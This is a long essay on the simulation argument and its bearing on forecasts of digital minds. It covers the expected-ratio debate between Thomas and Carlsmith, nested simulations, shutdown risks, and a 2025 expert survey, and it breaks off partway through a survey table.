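Carlsmith replied to Thomas's 2021 draft, which contains the same inequality. He grants that the conclusion follows if the expected ratio is high, but denies that we have to accept a high expected ratio. His objection concerns the three cases in the table, but with many more simulated people.

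Suppose a woman has never heard of the simulation argument and takes for granted that she is unsimulated. She assigns a 99% probability to humanity never running simulations and 1% to humanity running a million of them. She then learns from the classic argument that if there are a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, she must be a million times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated. She can't give being simulated a probability of a million times her original 1%, because probabilities can't exceed 100%, so she has to lower at least one of her original probabilities.

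Under Thomas's approach, she lowers the probabilities of the two cases in which she is unsimulated but keeps their ratio at 99 to 1. The odds that she is simulated are then about 10,000 to 1. Carlsmith points out that she doesn't have to keep that ratio. She could leave 99% on humanity never running simulations, move almost all of the remaining 1% to being simulated, and leave about one in 100 million on being unsimulated in a world full of simulations. In his view, Thomas first recognizes that this last case must be extremely improbable, but then treats it as only 99 times less probable than a world without simulations.

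The woman who follows Carlsmith satisfies the inequality. Supposing that she is unsimulated, her expected ratio is only about 0.01, and the odds that she is simulated are about 1 to 99. The dispute is therefore over whether an ordinary forecast, such as "a 1% chance of a million simulations", is her overall credence or her credence on the supposition that she is unsimulated. Adlam prefers to assign credences to whole possible worlds first and then divide each world's credence among the people in it, which would also block Thomas's conclusion here. If worlds full of simulations get a credence of 1%, the credence in being simulated cannot exceed 1%, however it is divided.

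Carlsmith's solution has an odd consequence. Suppose a government will toss a fair coin and, if it lands heads, run a million simulations of its citizens' lives. If a citizen gives heads a 50% chance overall and accepts the lesson of the classic argument, then she must be about 99.9999% sure that the coin will land tails, assuming she is not simulated. Yet on that assumption, it is an ordinary coin that nobody has tossed yet. Carlsmith admits that his solution is presumptuous in its own way, but thinks it is less so than being certain that we are simulated when simulations seem almost impossible.

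The inference from being unsimulated to tails resembles the doomsday argument's inference from our early place in history to an early end. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better Than Simulation Arguments* uses similar reasoning against Bostrom's conclusions. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, rejects this kind of reasoning. He imagines a 50% chance that humanity dies out after 100 billion people and a 50% chance that it lasts until there have been 100 quadrillion. He argues that a woman who learns she is the 70 billionth person should still give 50% to each, because once a person knows her own place in the world, her credences should match the known chances. The paper doesn't discuss simulations, but its principle suggests that an unsimulated citizen who knows her place in history should give 50% to heads.

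That would be a good reply to Carlsmith if the future of simulations depended on a coin toss. But nobody knows the chance that a mature civilisation will run ancestor simulations, and whether software can be conscious is not a matter of chance. For questions like these, the principle does not imply that the woman should keep her old forecast when she supposes that she is unsimulated.

If she changes it, however, she must replace it with a very confident forecast. To remain 99% sure that she is unsimulated, she must think that, if she is unsimulated, the chance of the ratio reaching a million is at most about one in 100 million. Evidence about politics or engineering seems unlikely to support such a low probability. If she can't believe it, she has to be less confident that she is unsimulated.

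## Whether building digital minds is evidence that we are simulated

A forecast about simulations should change as the technology develops. Many people who write about the simulation hypothesis think that our credence in being simulated should rise as the technology advances. If a laboratory simulated a town full of conscious people, they think, the rest of us would have more reason to suspect that we live in a simulation too.

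### Why progress seems to count in favour

Bostrom derives this view from his three claims, since evidence against the first two supports the third. If our civilisation came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, it would be less likely that nearly all civilisations die out before reaching it. In Gizmodo's *How Do We Know We're Not Living in a Computer Simulation?*, a collection of short answers from experts, he adds that if we still wanted to spend some of our resources on ancestor simulations as we neared the ability to run them, it would also look less likely that mature civilisations lack interest in them. We would then have more reason to think that we are simulated.

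Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that if we believe our civilisation will one day run many simulations of its ancestry, we should believe that we are probably in one now. He calls this an epistemic dependency. He thinks the probability of being simulated is greatest when a civilisation is able to create its own ancestor simulations, and quotes Bostrom's 2006 remark that if we were about to switch them on, this would justify "a high degree of confidence" that we are simulated.

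This reasoning treats our civilisation as a sample of civilisations in general. Suppose that either one civilisation in a million reaches the stage of running ancestor simulations, or half do. If ours were about to run some, that would favour the second possibility by 500,000 to 1. A single case can therefore be strong evidence, provided that simulated civilisations are as likely as unsimulated ones to reach that stage.

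### Simulated worlds that run no simulations

Thomas imagines finding a secret laboratory that runs quadrillions of simulations of whole worlds. He denies that this must make us more confident that we are simulated. His main reason comes from *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (Lewis 2013), a paper that defends the simulation argument. The vast majority of simulated worlds probably don't contain many simulations, so if we really knew that ours contained so many, this could be strong evidence that we are *not* simulated.

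If every world that runs simulations runs a hundred, each generation of worlds is a hundred times larger than the one before, and the last generation outnumbers all the others together. If the ground-level computers are finite, there must be a last generation, because those computers ultimately do the computing for every level.

The astronomer David Kipping makes a similar point in Gizmodo. Each level of simulation has less computing power than the one above it, so at the bottom there are worlds whose inhabitants can't build a computer capable of a convincing simulation. Since these worlds are the most numerous, he infers that we probably live in one. He sees something of a contradiction in assuming that simulations are possible and concluding that they are impossible where we live. But someone above us might be able to run simulations even if we never can. The real difficulty, which Birch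 raised, is that we would then have no experience of the computers the argument relies on.

To decide what the laboratory would show, Thomas uses the standard rule for updating odds on new evidence:

new odds of being simulated = old odds × Pr(evidence if simulated) / Pr(evidence if unsimulated)

Finding the laboratory is evidence that we are simulated only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to make such a discovery.

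### An example with 10,101 worlds

In one of Thomas's examples, people at the ground level run 100 simulated worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there. That makes 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 worlds. Only 101 of them run simulations, and 100 of those 101 are simulated. Suppose every world has the same number of people, and a woman learns that her world runs simulations. Her conclusion should depend on what she believed before.

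Suppose she was already sure of this structure. Before the discovery, 10,100 of the 10,101 worlds she might live in were simulated, so her credence in being simulated was 99.99%. The discovery leaves 101 worlds, of which 100 are simulated, so her credence falls to 100/101, or about 99%. The rule above gives the same result. An unsimulated person was certain to find that her world runs simulations, while a simulated person had only a 1 in 101 chance, so the odds that she is simulated fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

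Now suppose she had divided her credence evenly between this structure and a single unsimulated world in which nobody ever runs a simulation. Her credence in being simulated would have been about 50%. The discovery rules out the world without simulations and leaves only the 101 worlds in this structure, so her credence rises to 99%.

Finally, suppose she was sure that the ground level runs 100 simulated worlds and never lets any of them run their own. Since 100 of the 101 worlds are simulated, she began with a 99% credence in being simulated. But only the ground level runs simulations, so she now knows that she lives there.

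The table adds what each woman should think if she learned instead that her world will never run any simulations.

| What she believed before | Credence in being simulated | If her world runs simulations | If her world never will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the 10,101 worlds | 99.99% | 99% | 100% |
| Evenly split between those and one world without simulations | 50% | 99% | 49.7% |
| Sure that simulated worlds can't run their own | 99% | 0% | 100% |

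Thomas says that Lewis seems to think the key point of the simulation argument is the step from "there are no simulations in my world" to "I am simulated". The last column shows that this step works for someone who is already certain that simulations exist somewhere. For someone evenly split on whether they do, the same information slightly favours being unsimulated. The fact that we have no simulations so far isn't enough to put us in that column, since a world that will one day run simulations also has a period before it starts.

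The first two women end up at 99% because their earlier doubts about whether simulations exist no longer matter. Once they know that their own world runs simulations, they only need to compare the numbers of simulated and unsimulated worlds that do. Chalmers's credence of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. The same discovery should raise his credence if more than one simulated world runs simulations for every three unsimulated worlds that do, and lower it if fewer do.

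The evenly split woman's credence rises partly because she divided her credence between possible structures before asking where she was in them. Under the expected-ratio argument, she would first suppose that she is unsimulated, and then give each structure 50% on that supposition. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people would be 5,050, so her credence in being simulated would start at about 99.98%, and the discovery would lower it to 99%. Two people who both call themselves evenly split can therefore disagree about whether the discovery makes it more or less likely that they are simulated.

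Thomas also explains the result in terms of the reference class. If the woman keeps counting herself among everyone in a broadly similar world, she ignores the fact that her own world runs simulations, which is now relevant evidence. If she counts only people whose worlds run simulations, the expected ratio need not rise. In the case where she is sure of the 10,101 worlds, it falls from 10,100 to 100.

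### About to run simulations, and running them

The case in which simulated worlds can't run their own simulations may be close to what we should expect. Bostrom says that simulators could limit a simulated civilisation's computing power or end the civilisation. Unless the ground level has unlimited computing power, he says, most civilisations may therefore be simulated and never run genuine simulations of their own.

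This is compatible with his remark from 2006 only because that remark was about a civilisation that is *about to* switch its simulations on. If simulators nearly always intervene, a civilisation already running vast numbers of ancestor simulations has good evidence that it is not simulated.

Greene illustrates the difference with Margaret, a computer scientist who is writing a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life, with varied starting conditions and chance events. From inside, each simulation is indistinguishable from unsimulated reality. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run simulations herself. Margaret reasons that she is almost certainly simulated, unless the unsimulated Margaret fails to finish the program or decides not to use it.

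Greene points out that Margaret should therefore think she is more likely to be simulated if she decides to run the program and less likely if she decides not to, because the unsimulated Margaret probably reasons as she does. If Margaret decides against running the program, the unsimulated Margaret probably did too, and then there are no simulated Margarets.

Suppose she runs the program and is still there a minute later, reading the results. Every simulated Margaret who made that choice is gone, so she must be the unsimulated one. Her credence in being simulated falls from nearly 100% to zero. She made no mistake either time, because nearly all the Margarets who were about to run the program were simulated and none of those who read the results were.

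Humanity's position is less clear than Margaret's because she knows that the simulated Margarets face the same choice, while we don't know how far simulators would let a simulated civilisation develop. If they usually intervened decades before it could run ancestor simulations, then even being about to run them would be evidence that we are unsimulated. Our choices are also weaker evidence about what other civilisations do, because those civilisations may be much less like us than one Margaret is like another.

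The simulators could also let us think we had succeeded by supplying convincing output from computers that were not simulating anyone. Thomas points out that someone who finds the secret laboratory hears the machines "bleep and bloop" but cannot directly observe what is happening inside them. If she knows only that there appear to be simulations, this is strong evidence that she is simulated only if simulated people are much more likely than unsimulated people to encounter that appearance, and he sees no reason to think they are. For the same reason, the appearance of simulations would be weaker evidence that she is unsimulated than knowing that the simulations were real. The discovery also would not make it likely that she lives in one of the simulations she has found, though the question is harder if some of them contain exact duplicates of her.

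### Which digital minds count

All these examples concern simulated worlds whose inhabitants are in a position like ours. Most of the digital minds that people expect in the next few decades would not be in that position. A conscious chatbot that answers questions all day has no childhood memories and doesn't experience itself as a human being on Earth. Bostrom says he concentrated on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether an indifference principle applies to minds very different from one another. A billion conscious chatbots would therefore not increase the number of simulated people we might be.

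In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many AI systems will have enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. He leaves open whether these systems are conscious, so his totals may include some that feel nothing. Adding up his median forecasts for each use gives about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. He expects chatbots to dominate until 2035, working as companions, teachers, secretaries and therapists.

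The category that matters for the simulation hypothesis is Shiller's "simulants", systems that live mainly inside simulated environments and pursue their own goals there. People might create them for entertainment, art or research. They score 0.87 out of 1 on his scale of "mindedness", the same as virtual friends, so we can't use the scale to identify which systems are in a position like ours. He calls simulants highly speculative, because they serve no obvious need and might be controversial, but says they could be the largest group.

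For the decade to 2035, Shiller doesn't expect simulants to be significant in the median case, but they are among the main contributors to his expected total because a few unlikely scenarios contain so many of them. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people can be high for the same reason. Someone who accepts the expected-ratio argument should therefore care more about those scenarios than about the billion or so chatbots and other systems in the median forecast.

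The philosopher Paul Franceschi objects in Gizmodo that simulated people might know they are simulated. If most of them did, he says, we could use them as our reference class and conclude that we are not simulated, and there is no prior reason to use people who don't know instead. But our own ignorance of whether we are simulated is a reason to use people who don't know. Suppose that for each unsimulated person there are a billion simulated people who know what they are and a million who don't. Someone who doesn't know should ignore the billion, but simulated people still outnumber unsimulated people by a million to one among those who remain. Franceschi is more persuasive when he suggests that a future civilisation might forbid keeping simulated people in ignorance, since that would reduce the number who are in our position.

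Historical research would be the most worrying use, because it needs large numbers of people who don't know that they are simulated. Greene gives the example of studying what caused the First World War. Researchers would have to run the simulation many times with different starting conditions to look for trends, whereas somebody who only wanted to experience the war would need just one simulation or a few. Growing interest in this kind of research would be stronger evidence that we are simulated than any number of AI companions.

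### How likely conscious simulations are

*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023) defines a large-scale social simulation as one that models at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, whether or not they are conscious. Simple ones are already feasible. Saad, who later co-wrote the 2025 expert survey, thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run thousands of large-scale social simulations within a century, unless catastrophe or strict regulation stops them. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress continues.

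If they do become feasible, he gives these probabilities to what happens next:

- about 60% that people intentionally run them in large numbers, meaning at least thousands
- about 40% that people do so unwittingly, without believing that the simulated minds are conscious
- about 25% that nobody runs them in large numbers, for example because of a universal ban or because AI systems take control and choose not to

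The first two can both happen, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Together they leave a 75% chance that somebody runs conscious simulations in large numbers, if doing so is feasible. Multiplying this by the 60% chance of feasibility gives an overall chance of 45%.

That figure can't be used as the probability of a high ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. A thousand simulations with ten thousand people each would contain ten million people, about one for every 800 people alive today. Saad chose his thresholds to study catastrophic risks, and ten million suffering people are enough for that purpose. A high ratio would require far more simulated people, with lives that seem from the inside like lives in our century. We could also run conscious simulations for years before anybody noticed, which is a problem for anyone waiting for evidence.

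### What each advance would show

Chalmers's list of sim blockers helps to separate how different achievements in AI bear on whether we are simulated. One blocker is that intelligent simulated beings are impossible, which progress in AI has made much harder to believe. Saad likewise treats evidence that we will be able to engineer human-level intelligence as support for the simulation argument. A conscious chatbot would add to the case by refuting the view that no software can feel anything. But it would still leave some doubt about whether a simulated human could be conscious, and it would give us almost no evidence about whether anyone would want to simulate our century.

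A single conscious simulated human would be much more informative. If we learned for certain that such people are possible, Chalmers's minimum credence in being simulated would rise from 25% to 50%, and his doubter's credence would rise from 1% to 10%. In practice the changes would be smaller, since no experiment could make us certain that a simulated person was conscious.

Discovering that our world runs whole populations of simulated people could lower our credence that we are simulated, but discovering one simulated person would have much less of this effect. Simulating a single brain takes little extra computing, so simulators would have less reason to prevent it, and its existence would be weaker evidence that our world is not simulated. Early achievements therefore seem likely to mostly raise our credence, while success on a very large scale could lower it.

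People who lead the work on digital minds might also have a reason to think they are simulated that the rest of us lack. Bostrom suggests that simulators may be more interested in unusually influential people, and may run partial simulations in which only a few key figures are conscious. Famous people would then make up an outsized share of all simulated people, though Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning murky. Suppose that simulators run 1,000 full simulations of our century and a million partial ones that include only its most famous people. The odds of being simulated would be about a million to one for a famous person and 1,000 to one for anyone else. Both should be nearly certain that they are simulated, so fame makes a practical difference only if full simulations are rare or don't exist.

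### Being reminded of the hypothesis

In Gizmodo, Bostrom also says that recent progress in game graphics and AI has made it easier for people to find the simulation hypothesis plausible. That is a claim about psychology, and it could be true even if the progress were no evidence for the hypothesis. Better graphics are weak evidence because the simulation argument already assumes that a mature civilisation can produce a convincing world. Anyone who accepted this ten years ago learns very little from a more realistic game.

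The video game designer Rizwan Virk, also in Gizmodo, expects us to reach the "simulation point" soon, when we can make simulated worlds indistinguishable from reality, with AI characters indistinguishable from biological ones. If we can do this within a few decades, he argues, a more advanced civilisation has probably done it already, and we are inside its simulation. But a character that nobody can tell from a person can still feel nothing. Virk's argument also requires that the more advanced civilisation exists and wants to simulate large numbers of people like us, and better game characters are not evidence for either.

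Thinking about digital minds naturally leads to the simulation hypothesis, because the two subjects share many premises. Having that thought is not itself evidence that we are simulated. Bostrom notes that both simulated and unsimulated civilisations would think about the simulation argument and draw the same conclusions from it. If people in both are equally likely to have the thought, having it does not change the odds that we are simulated.

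A reminder can still give someone a good reason to change her mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that humanity will one day run a million simulations of our century, but has never asked whether she might be in one. When a colleague asks, she puts the chance at 1%. If she accepts the indifference principle, these estimates are inconsistent, and she has to raise the 1% or lower the 30%.

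She has learned nothing new about computers, brains or future civilisations. Her figures were inconsistent before her colleague spoke, and she could have corrected them years earlier. Once she has corrected them, she has no reason to raise her credence again when a film or a survey about digital minds reminds her of the hypothesis. But she would have to reconsider it if she heard that historians had raised the money to simulate a conscious village.

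## What the hypothesis would change in a forecast

A forecaster who has assigned a probability to being simulated has to account for it in her other forecasts. If we are simulated, digital minds may already exist, and in far greater numbers than people on Earth will ever create. Our world may also end early or have a limit on how much computing it can contain. How much these possibilities matter depends on what she is forecasting, as simple calculations with illustrative figures can show.

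### When the first digital minds appeared

A purely simulated person is a digital mind. If that is what we are, the first digital minds already exist, whatever happens in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster has 25% credence in this, and thinks that otherwise there is a 5% chance that a digital mind exists by now. Her overall answer should be

25% + (75% × 5%) ≈ 29%

Nearly all of that comes from the simulation hypothesis rather than from her views about current AI systems. The table gives the same calculation for other starting forecasts, and for someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that they are simulated.

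| Chance that a digital mind exists by some date, if we are not simulated | Overall, with 1% credence in being simulated | Overall, with 25% credence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 29% |
| 20% | 21% | 40% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 81% |

The effect is largest for early dates, where she has few other reasons to expect a digital mind. It can also shift the year by which she thinks a digital mind is as likely as not. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed gave median forecasts of 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. If she accepts those forecasts on the assumption that we are not simulated, that year is 2050. If she also has 25% credence that we are simulated, her overall forecast reaches 50% when the forecast for an unsimulated world reaches a third. That happens in about 2037, 13 years earlier, even though her views about AI are the same.

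The hypothesis would also change forecasts about the order of events. Most of the experts doubted that digital minds would arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that at least matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. They thought the first digital mind would most likely be an AI system built by machine learning. If we are purely simulated, simulated people existed long before AGI or any digital mind built by machine learning.

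Only the pure version of the hypothesis implies that digital minds already exist, since biosims have biological brains. If we discovered that we were biosims, we would still know of a civilisation that may well have made some digital minds. It is also unclear what year a forecast should give for the first digital mind, since the simulators' calendar need not match ours, though the pure version would imply that digital minds already exist whichever calendar we used.

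### How many there are

If everyone on Earth is purely simulated, there are already about eight billion digital minds. Shiller's median forecasts for AI systems add up to about 1.3 billion by 2050, so we would outnumber them about six to one. Caviola and Saad asked when digital minds' total welfare capacity, meaning how much they can be benefited or harmed, would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. Our world alone would pass the billion mark, but reaching a trillion would take 125 such worlds running at once.

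The simulators could have made far more than that. Greene repeats, as a conservative estimate, that one computer could simulate the whole of human history a million times every second. With about 100 billion people in each history, that is 10¹⁷ lives a second. As an illustration, take a forecaster who has only 1% credence that anyone has run such a computer, and who assumes that they ran it for a single second. This adds 10¹⁵ to the number of digital minds she should expect, which is nearly 800,000 times Shiller's total for 2050. (Lives ever lived are not the same as minds that exist in one year, but the difference hardly matters with a factor this large.)

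Her median forecast would barely move, because 1% is too little to shift the middle of the distribution. Her 90th percentile, the number she thinks has only a 10% chance of being exceeded, would also change little until her credence in such simulators passed 10%, when it would jump to the simulators' figure. Her expected total, however, would depend almost entirely on her guess about simulators, so a forecaster can mostly ignore the simulators' minds if she reports medians but not if she reports expected totals.

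If we live in a simulation, we may not share it with eight billion other conscious people. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that simulations needing fewer resources to produce a given set of observations should be more common, so most simulations are probably small and centred on one person. The other people in such a world might feel nothing. But someone estimating which kind of simulation she is in should count conscious people, not simulations. One full simulation of today's Earth contains as many conscious people as eight billion simulations with one conscious person each, so the small simulations would have to outnumber the full ones by more than eight billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

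### Why our world might be shut down

A forecaster could avoid all these changes by counting only the digital minds that people on Earth create. Her forecast would still depend on whether our world lasts long enough for people to create them.

Greene argues that it is dangerous for simulated people to start simulations of their own, because the ground-level computers must do the computing for every level. A computer that simulates itself running a simulation of itself, and so on, never finishes. Even without a strict loop, nested simulations take computing power away from everything else the simulators want to run. He calls this the hanging problem.

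Tomasik's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes a calculation of how fast the demand for computing resources could grow. If every simulation runs a million more, the sixteenth generation contains 10⁹⁶ simulations, which is 10,000 times the number of bits available if every particle in the universe were part of a computer.

Greene predicts the simulators' response from what programmers do now. When a program gets stuck in a loop or exhausts the machine's memory, programmers usually terminate it. They could write programs that modify themselves instead, but they rarely do, because ending a program and restarting it is simpler and safer. Greene admits there may be little reason to think advanced programmers would keep this habit.

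Greene has a further reason to expect termination, which he calls the relevance problem. Simulators could prevent nested simulations by changing the laws of physics so that our simulation computers failed, or by removing our desire to build them. But researchers who want to know how history would have gone under different conditions can't use a run in which physics or human psychology suddenly changes. They would also need a great many runs, so one that used up the computer's capacity would interfere with the others. Simulators who only wanted entertainment might not mind the changes. Greene starts by assuming that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment, since present-day interest in simulations seems to be split between the two purposes.

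The simulators could also permit only a few levels of nesting. This would be of limited help to us, because we wouldn't know how many levels they permitted or whether we were already on the last one.

A growing population or a colony on another planet would also use more of the simulators' computing power. Greene replies that these demands have a limit that simulators could in principle predict, whereas the demands of simulations that start further simulations have no limit. He puts a giant computer simulating billions of euphoric people in the safer category. By his reasoning, digital minds are not especially dangerous in themselves, and a billion AI companions would be less of a risk than one machine running ancestor simulations.

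Turchin and colleagues are more pessimistic. They rank ten possible causes of shutdown from most to least probable. Overloaded computers come first, and the end of a simulation run to study how a civilisation creates superintelligent AI comes second. Such a simulation would have served its purpose soon after the AI appeared, and it would also need much more computing power, because the AI would probably start simulations of its own. If they are right, our world would be most likely to end around the time most experts expect digital minds to arrive. The ranking is only their judgement, though, and they attach no probabilities to it.

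The effect on a forecast is smaller than the drama suggests. Suppose a forecaster has 20% credence that we are simulated, the figure that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom, and thinks that a simulated world has a 50% chance of being shut down before it can produce a vast population of digital minds. Leaving shutdown aside, she gives such a population a 50% chance. Her forecast becomes

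(80% × 50%) + (20% × 50% × 50%) = 45%

Both 50% figures are invented, but the first has little effect on her forecast. Even if she were certain that every simulated world is shut down in time, her forecast would fall only to 40%, because she still has 80% credence that nobody can switch our world off. The first figure matters much more for someone who accepts Thomas's argument and is 99% confident of being simulated. That person's forecast would fall from 50% to about 25% with the same chance of shutdown, and to 0.5% if shutdown were certain.

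### Experiments that could reveal a simulation

Greene worries about a second trigger. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage have proposed searching the most energetic cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simulation. If they found nothing, we would learn very little, because a good simulation could hide the grid. But if they found convincing signs and the discovery changed the course of history, our world would no longer resemble the simulators' past and would be of little use to their researchers.

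Greene compares the experiment to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If safety reviewers had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, he argues, the physicists would have needed extreme benefits to justify going ahead. He thinks philosophical arguments do not carry the same risk, because unsimulated people would produce them too.

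The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham think the experiments are safe. Their reply is a series of fallback positions, so that Greene has to defeat every one of them:

1. The simulators may be simulated themselves, or suspect it. They would then want to see what happens in a world that finds out, and might even end worlds that seemed unlikely to.
2. Even if the simulators care only about unsimulated worlds, the discovery would change little. People would still have careers, wars and a changing climate to deal with, and a great many of them already believe that somebody made the world.
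3. Even if the discovery changed a great deal, people at the ground level could come to the same belief through a faulty experiment. A simulated discovery would show the simulators what would happen next.
4. Even if an experiment could crash the simulation or disturb its laws, this would be bad programming, and there is no reason to expect it from these experiments more than from anything else we do.
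5. Even if a tiny danger remains, a rule of extreme caution gives no guidance, because there is also a tiny chance that the simulators will end worlds that do *not* look for the answer.

The second position is the least convincing, because proof that someone could switch off the world would probably affect people outside physics too. But the third position does not depend on the second, and it weakens Greene's case considerably. A discovery spoils the research only if nothing like its effects could occur in an unsimulated world, and people in such a world could clearly react in similar ways if they mistakenly believed they were in a simulation.

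None of this answers the hanging problem, since the reply concerns experiments, not simulations within simulations. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham even expect about as many levels of simulation as the ground level can support, which implies that the worlds on the last level cannot add another. The hanging problem is the more important of Greene's two worries for a forecaster of digital minds, because the forecaster is predicting large amounts of computing, perhaps including simulated populations, and not measurements of cosmic rays.

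### The far future

Saad points out that the risk of shutdown matters even if nobody can reduce it. A small, constant chance of shutdown every year would reduce the expected value of distant outcomes more than that of near ones, which weakens the case for work aimed at the far future. At an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, a world has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten thousand.

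Those figures are for a world that is certainly simulated. With 20% credence in being simulated, the chance that nobody shuts us down is 98% over a century, 87% over a thousand years and 80% over ten thousand. It never falls below 80%, because an unsimulated world does not face this risk. So shutdown can remove at most a fifth of the expected value of the far future, which is small compared with the other uncertainties about it. Saad's point has much more force for someone who is nearly certain of being simulated.

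Tomasik reaches a more dramatic result by counting consequences differently. He thinks most simulations are probably short, because the computing needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. He also counts the effects of a choice across all the copies of a person who make it. If I help animals this year, so do my copies, and their help matters even in worlds that will end in a few decades. But if I try to improve the far future, only the copies whose worlds have a far future achieve anything, and he assumes that these are the unsimulated ones.

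His formula for how much more the far future matters than the near term is approximately

T × D / (R + F)

T is how much more intense and controllable future experiences are than present ones, and D is a discount for how hard the future ones are to influence. R is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two divided by all the experience in an average civilisation's future. F is the fraction of that future experience that occurs in simulated worlds at our stage of history, on the verge of colonising space.

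Tomasik guesses that T is 10,000, D is 1/1,000 and R is below 10⁻³⁰. If nobody ever simulates worlds like ours, F is zero, and the far future matters more than 10³¹ times as much as the near term. If F is one in a million, the ratio drops to 10 million. A forecaster who sees only a 1% chance that simulations are that common would still get a ratio of only about a billion. These ratios still strongly favor work on the far future, but Tomasik stresses that other plausible inputs could favor near-term work instead.

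People may also be able to influence whether a shutdown happens, since several of the possible triggers Saad lists depend partly on us. These include heavy use of computing, the creation of superintelligent AI that the simulators might fear, and the loss of whatever made our world interesting. Simulators might also end a world on moral grounds if it contained too much suffering. That would make a future with vast numbers of miserable digital minds less likely than it otherwise seems, without changing the likelihood of a future with vast numbers of happy ones.

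The right response to these triggers is less clear. Superintelligent AI might provoke a shutdown, but Saad notes that it might also help prevent one. He considers whether to trigger a shutdown deliberately to escape something worse, but warns that doing so too early could be a catastrophic moral error. Experience doesn't help much either. Turchin and colleagues observe that people had discussed the simulation argument for about 20 years without ending the world, but this is weak evidence that discussion is safe, because if it had ended the world, nobody would be left to observe that.

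### A limit on computing

Simulators who wanted to save computing power could limit how much of it our world contained instead of ending the world. They would have a reason to do so if, as Tomasik thinks, emulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a real one at least as big. Turchin and colleagues expect worlds nested several simulations deep to use as little computing power as possible, because each world can give only part of its own to the simulations it runs.

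Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds before 2050, and that the number will depend more on how many people want them. If simulators capped that number, demand might at some point stop affecting it, contrary to an assumption behind ordinary forecasts.

Suppose that simulating a digital mind takes as much computing as simulating a human brain, and that the simulators will run at most ten times as many minds as there are people today. With eight billion humans, that leaves room for 72 billion digital minds. Suppose also that a forecaster would otherwise give a 50% chance that there will ever be a trillion digital minds. If she has 20% credence that we are simulated, and thinks half of simulated worlds have such a limit, her forecast falls to 45%, as it did with shutdown. Her forecast that there will be at least a billion digital minds does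 not change, because a billion is well below the limit.

Any limit on our computing would have to be above what we already use. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin network performed about 10²³ operations per second in 2019, and note that simulators could not easily approximate this work. Simulating every living human brain would take about 10²⁴ operations per second by the lower of Bostrom's two estimates. The comparison is loose because Bitcoin machines repeat one specialised calculation, but it suggests that the simulators had already accepted a noticeable increase in the computing they had to do.

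From inside a simulation, a ceiling might look like an ordinary slowdown, with chips that stopped improving or data centres that became too expensive to build. Greene's relevance problem applies here too, because researchers would not want to alter our technology in ways that made our history unrealistic. A gradual slowdown would be less of a problem for them than sudden computer failures, since it could also happen in an unsimulated world. For the same reason, we could not tell that simulators had caused it.

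### Forecasts that barely move

The hypothesis therefore matters most for forecasts of first dates, total numbers and events centuries away. It matters much less for many questions a government or company would ask. Caviola and Saad also asked experts what would happen within ten years of the first digital mind: how many people would believe that digital minds existed, how much support there would be for legal protections, and what share of digital minds would come from companies. The answers depend on how people on Earth behave, and people in a realistic simulation should behave much as they would outside one.

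Ten years leaves little time for a shutdown to affect a forecast. If a forecaster thinks she has a 20% chance of being in a simulation, and that a simulated world has a 1% chance of ending in that decade, her 60% forecast that some law will pass falls to 59.9%. Someone who agrees with Turchin and colleagues might expect AGI within the decade and give a simulated world a 50% chance of ending soon afterwards. Her forecast could fall as far as 54%, unless the question already assumes that the world survives.

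How much the simulation hypothesis changes a forecast also depends on how the question is worded. The hypothesis has almost no bearing on which company will build the most conscious AI systems. But if the question is who makes the most digital minds, with no restriction to Earth, the answer may be the simulators.

Belief in the hypothesis could also change public opinion, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Anyone convinced that she is purely simulated should say that digital minds exist, even if she has never met an AI system she thought was conscious.

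## How forecasters have excluded the hypothesis

Anyone who asks experts about digital minds decides, explicitly or by omission, whether simulators' minds count. In their 2025 survey, Caviola and Saad told experts before any forecasting questions to leave out digital minds that come from outside our civilisation. Other forecasters have mostly not addressed the issue, so readers have to infer from the wording of each question what the answers include.

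### The survey and its numbers

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They recruited participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and professional contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. Of the 67, 18 worked mainly on digital minds, 18 on AI research or policy, and 7 on forecasting. Another 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, and the remaining 4 claimed no specific expertise. The estimated completion time was about half an hour, but the median participant took 68 minutes.

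Caviola and Saad warn that their sample is likely to be biased, since people willing to spend an hour on digital minds probably take them more seriously than their colleagues do. They also asked participants how connected they were to the communities around LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum, websites where people discuss the risks of AI and the long-term future. The median answer was 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. These ties may have raised the forecasts. They also make it likely that many participants already knew Bostrom's argument, which could have affected how they read a question that did not mention simulators.

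| What participants estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that digital minds are possible in principle | 90% | 86% |
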